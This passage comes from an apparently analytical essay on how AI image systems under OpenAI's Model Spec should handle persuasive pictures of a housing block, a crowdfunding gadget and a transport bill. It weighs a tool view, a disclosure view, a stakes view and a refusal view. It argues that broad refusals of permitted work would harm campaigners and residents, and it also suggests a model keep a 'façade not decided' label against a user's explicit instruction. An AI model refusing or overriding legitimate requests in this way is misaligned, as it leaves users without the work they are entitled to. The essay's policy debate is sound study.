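OpenAI is stricter about politics. In the 2025 version, a root rule forbade content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group, but the model could still write persuasive material for a broad audience, such as a speech supporting a candidate. OpenAI added that its separate usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying.

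These political limits don't depend on accuracy. A careful picture tailored to pensioners who fear losing their parking might break the root rule, even though a campaigner could ask for a wildly unrealistic picture of a street aimed at the general public and stay within it.

The table separates what OpenAI has published from what it might mean for a proposal.

| Published by OpenAI | Possible meaning for a picture of a proposal (inference) |
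|---|---|
| State assumptions when a request is unclear | Tell the requester which material details the system invented |
| Only an explicit instruction overrides truthfulness | Don't add false details on the strength of a vague word such as "convincing" |
| Attend to the people a task affects | Consider neighbours, backers and voters as well as the requester |
| Decline prohibited help, but suggest another way to reach a legitimate goal | Decline to fake a survey record, and offer a plain block over a site photograph |
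| Don't manipulate a particular group's political views | Don't tune a street picture to one age group's fears |

The second row matters most in practice. A user who writes "Make it convincing" is asking for persuasion and has not given the model permission to invent tenants.

A model may fail to follow the rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version of the Model Spec. In the 2025 audit by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI has since retired that model from ChatGPT, so the figure is mainly a reason not to assume that the rules describe how models behave.

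The rules also apply to the model, not the whole product. OpenAI treats an image generator as a tool that the model can call, so a chatbot may follow every rule when it writes the prompt and still receive a picture full of details it never asked for. It would have to inspect the picture to find them.

Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to help a model in a hard case. A persuasive picture of a proposal is a hard case because the requester has a legitimate aim and most of the picture may be harmless. There are at least four defensible views of what the system should do.

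### Treating the system as a tool

On the first view, the system is a tool and the requester is responsible for how people use the picture. OpenAI's 2025 rules support much of this view. They call the assistant "fundamentally a tool" for users and software companies, and bar the model from acting as an enforcer of laws or morality. Under these rules, if someone asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write the plan, and raising ethical questions first counts as a violation.

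The best argument for this view is that the requester usually knows far more than the system. A developer knows whether the architect has chosen brick, who will see the picture and what caption will go with it. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what will happen to its output. A council can also question a developer and ask for documents, and a regulator can order the developer to withdraw an advertisement, but neither can do much to a chatbot.

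Free expression is another argument for this view. If a few AI companies decided which futures were realistic enough to draw, they would have great influence over what people could campaign for. Someone who wants to show a motorway turned into a park should not have to convince a software company that the park is affordable.

But the argument from knowledge works only for details the requester chose. The system, or at least the chatbot that reads the request and sees the result, is better placed than the requester to notice details nobody asked for, such as full shops or midsummer sun.

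### Telling the requester what the system invented

The system could make the picture as requested and then tell the requester which material details it invented, leaving every decision to them. For the six-storey block, it might tell the developer that it assumed a brick façade and four open shops, and that the loading bay is not visible.

The system only needs to check whether the request or the uploaded drawings mention brick, which it can do even though it has no way to find out whether the block will be brick. A model may overlook details it treats as normal, such as sunshine, but the check would still catch many inventions that the developer would otherwise publish without noticing.

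Users may also find the notes annoying. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes fewer unnecessary caveats as an improvement in a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant. A list of every invented detail would include unnecessary caveats, so the system should report only the material details, in a sentence or two.

The more serious weakness is that the requester can ignore the note, so it does little to stop a dishonest developer, though it helps an honest one avoid a mistake. The note does at least make responsibility clearer. In the Melbourne case, the architect's warning left the developer unable to plead ignorance, and a written note from an AI system could do the same if someone keeps the conversation.

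### Increasing the duties with the stakes

A third view is that the system should take more care when the audience relies more on the picture and has more to lose. Someone who wants a picture of a treehouse for a child's bedroom needs no warnings. A developer seeking support at a public consultation should get a more careful picture, because neighbours may decide whether to object after seeing little else.

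This resembles how people already handle such pictures. British landscape architects put more effort into a picture when the scheme is likely to have a greater impact, and the FTC asks for stronger evidence when a false claim would do more harm. Extending the idea to AI systems is an inference, but it fits OpenAI's new emphasis on the people a task affects. It also avoids adding caveats to every playful picture.

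The system cannot be sure how much is at stake, because a requester can say that a picture is just for fun and then take it to a hearing. It can look for clues, such as a street address, an application number or the word "consultation", and ask one question if the intended use is still unclear. It should then accept the answer, because a system that interrogated everyone would be too frustrating to use, and a requester who lies about the use is responsible for the lie.

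Some people would call these extra duties paternalistic. A passage Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's October 2026 version addresses a related worry. Under it, the model may raise consequences a user has overlooked, but should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. The example is an angry email the sender might regret.

That passage concerns users' own interests. When a developer asks for a picture for the neighbours, the neighbours are the ones at risk, so protecting them is not paternalistic towards the developer. The charge of paternalism has more force on the neighbours' behalf, because a system that assumes they cannot recognise a sales picture may be underestimating them. Only a survey of people like them could settle that.

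### Declining some requests

The fourth view is that the system should refuse a few requests outright. In one example from OpenAI's 2025 rules, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help, then offer information about appeals and patient advocates. By analogy, a system could decline to fabricate a survey record for a planning hearing and offer to make an illustrative picture instead.

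An AI system has good reason to refuse to make false evidence, because an inspector relies on evidence in a way that nobody relies on a poster. False evidence also damages the hearing for everyone, including people who never saw the picture. Refusing would prevent very little of value, since a fake survey has hardly any honest use.

An AI system can easily refuse too often, however. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should never refuse unless the ranking of instructions requires it. A system that refused to make any unrealistic picture would turn away most campaigners and nearly all architects at the start of a project.

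Broad refusals would also favour wealthy requesters. If an AI system refused to make a persuasive picture, a large developer could have its own studio make one, but a residents' group relying on a free chatbot might have no alternative. Developers' flattering pictures would still circulate, without many of the pictures that opponents would have made in reply.

A narrower test would be to refuse when the requester wants the picture to make a claim about the present or past look true, but has indicated that it is false. The claim might be that a surveyor measured the site, that a device passed a test or that a building is finished. The system can often recognise such a request from its wording, without judging whether the proposed future is plausible. This test is an inference from the signature example and the court decisions on mock-ups, and no company has published it as a rule for proposals.

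### A six-storey block for a public consultation

Suppose a developer uploads the drawings and a photograph of a street corner and asks for a convincing picture of the six-storey block for a public consultation. The drawings show four shops and a loading bay on the side street. Nobody has chosen the façade material or signed a tenant. The table gives one reasonable way to apply each view.

| View | What the system asks | What it draws or changes | What it discloses |
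|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Nothing | A brick block with full shops in summer | Only what the law requires |
| Tell the requester | Nothing | The same picture | Tells the developer that the brick and the tenants are invented and the loading bay is missing |
| Stakes | Whether the façade and tenants are settled | Keeps the photographed street, uses a plain façade, and adds a winter view that includes the loading bay | Puts "façade not decided" in the picture and supplies a short list of assumptions |
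| Refusal | Whether anyone will submit it as evidence | An illustrative picture, but no fake verified view | States that no survey supports the position or size of the block |

The stakes view gives the neighbours the most useful picture, and it adds little work. The developer has already uploaded the drawings, so the system only needs to ask what the façade will be made of. If the developer says brick, the system should draw brick and list it as the developer's statement. The system cannot verify the answer, but the list shows where it came from.

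The drawings may contain instructions, such as a note to leave bins and the loading bay out of marketing views. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, text in an uploaded file carries no authority unless the user gives it some. The model should therefore treat the note as information and ask the developer about it if the omission is material.

The case is harder if the developer admits that the façade is undecided but still wants it drawn in brick, without the words "façade not decided". OpenAI's rules would probably let the model comply, because the instruction is explicit. If the image is for a consultation, the model would do better to draw the brick, keep the words and explain why. This small refusal would be only a slight inconvenience, because the developer could crop the words out in seconds. The benefit is also modest, but someone would have to remove the warning deliberately and could not blame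 an image generator's default settings.

Suppose a resident who opposes the scheme asks for a picture of the same block looming over a school playground. The resident has no survey or 3D model, so a system that required either would help the developer make a case but refuse to help the resident.

The AI system should ask for the height and position in the published application, draw the block at that size as nearly as it can, and mark the picture as an estimate. Grey skies would be acceptable as mood. Both a shadow across the playground at noon and the developer's sunny pavement would need some support, such as a calculation from the height, the date and the direction of the sun.

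### A device without a prototype for a crowdfunding page

Two founders want a photograph of their pocket translator in use at a street market. They have a sketch of the case but no working electronics, and they plan to put the picture on a crowdfunding page.

If the system is only a tool, it makes the photograph and leaves the founders to comply with consumer law and the crowdfunding site's rules. They may not know that Kickstarter bans photorealistic renderings and simulated demonstrations of hardware. Kickstarter could reject their page, or hundreds of backers on a more permissive site could think the device works.

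A system that reported the details it invented would make the same photograph, then tell the founders that it had made up the screen, the buttons and the apparently instant translation. This could help the founders as well as their backers. An image generator might show the device as thin as a credit card, and without being told, the founders might not realise until later that they had advertised something with no room for a battery.

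On the stakes view, the system would first ask whether a prototype exists and which site the page is for. Backers pay before they can inspect anything and may never receive the product, so the stakes are high even if each pledge is small. The system would replace the market photograph with a clean drawing of the case, with "concept, no working prototype" across it. It could show the conversation as a storyboard headed "planned use", which viewers are less likely to mistake for a recording.

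Under the narrow refusal test, the system would decline to make the photograph of the translator working, because backers would take it as evidence of a test that never happened. It would offer the drawing and the storyboard instead, and perhaps a list of what the founders need to test before making any claim about speed. It could still make a realistic still of the case for a site that allows renderings, as long as the picture makes clear that the device is a concept.

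The case for refusing is stronger here than for the block. The founders have told the system that the device does not work, so it doesn't have to work that out for itself. OpenAI says its August 2026 revision also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A request for a photograph of a device in use seems to contain such a premise, though applying the rule to pictures is an inference.

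Founders who learn that honesty leads to a refusal may claim to have a prototype next time. The system could ask for a photograph of the prototype and work from that. This would take an honest founder a minute, but a dishonest one could generate the photograph with another system. No rule for one system can prevent that. The crowdfunding site is better placed to check, because it can ask for a live demonstration before it takes anyone's money.

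The objection about wealthy requesters also applies here, since an electronics company can pay a studio to stage the same scene. But the unfairness to a small start-up is easier to accept because this refusal protects ordinary backers, while a broad refusal in a planning dispute would mostly silence ordinary residents.

### A street after a transport bill

Suppose a campaign group asks an AI system for a photorealistic picture of the local high street after a transport bill passes, to persuade people to sign a petition. The bill would pay for a bus lane and wider pavements, and the transport authority forecasts 10% less traffic.

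| View | What the system asks | What it draws or changes | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Nothing | A nearly car-free street in evening light | Only what the law requires |
| Tell the requester | Nothing | The same picture | Tells the campaign that the forecast does not support the missing cars |
| Stakes | What the bill pays for, and whether there is a forecast | The bus lane and pavements in the bill, with nine cars for every ten in the "before" photograph | Puts "If the bill passes" in the picture, with the source of the traffic figure |
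| Refusal | Whether the picture is aimed at a particular group | The poster, but no fake news photograph and no version that plays on one group's fears | Explains which part it declined |

The campaign is entitled to advocate, and readers expect a poster to take a side, so the system shouldn't insist on showing the tax bill or the construction work. It should concentrate on what the picture itself shows, such as the number of cars. If the campaign has no forecast, the system can still draw the street with a heading such as "What if our high street looked like this?" and without precise promises about traffic or bus times.

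A group opposing the bill should get the same treatment. If it asks for a picture of traffic jams on every side street, the system should ask whether any forecast predicts them and, if none does, present the scene as a fear. A system that questioned only one side would be taking part in the campaign. An auditor could test for this by sending matched requests from supporters and opponents and comparing the questions, pictures and caveats they receive.

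Refusing all political pictures would help whoever prefers the present arrangement, though it would look neutral. Supporters of a new street need somebody to draw it, while anyone can photograph the existing one. People already tend to judge a proposed street more harshly than an identical one that exists, and a blanket refusal would add to that disadvantage.

OpenAI's 2025 rules for its model let it write persuasive political material for a general audience, but the company's usage policies prohibited campaigning and lobbying. The model might therefore make the campaign's poster without objection, although the group could break the company's terms by using it. Volunteers are unlikely to have read those terms, so the system should mention the restriction before they build a campaign around the picture.

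### Marketing apps and automatic publishing

All three requesters use a general-purpose system directly and see the picture before anyone else does. Many people will instead use an app that another company has built on the model. A property-marketing app could instruct the model to show good weather and full shops in every picture. OpenAI ranks that instruction above the user's and notes that users may not be aware of such instructions.

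An estate agent who asked the app for an honest view of a street in January might then receive a sunny one and never learn why, in which case the picture would mislead the agent as well as the audience. A duty to tell the requester about invented details would protect the agent only if it ranked above the app owner's instructions, because otherwise the owner could switch it off. OpenAI has not published such a rule for pictures of proposals. The rule would restrict what software companies can sell, but an app could still make the sunny picture if it told the agent what it had added.

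A developer might also tell an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to create a consultation page, illustrate it and put it online. Neighbours could then see a picture that leaves out the loading bay before anyone at the company had looked at it, so a note to the requester would come too late.

OpenAI's 2025 rules told models to favour actions that they can easily reverse and that cause little disruption to users and non-users. This was part of a root rule on side effects, but Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 version made it a user-level principle, so a user can now explicitly override it. A posted picture is easy to remove from the original page, but not from other sites where people have shared it or from the memory of those who have seen it.

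An agent should therefore show the developer the picture and a list of the two or three material details it invented, then wait for approval before publishing. This is an inference from the rules on side effects. Waiting for approval would slow the job by a few minutes. If the developer approves the page without reading the list, the developer is responsible for what the neighbours see.
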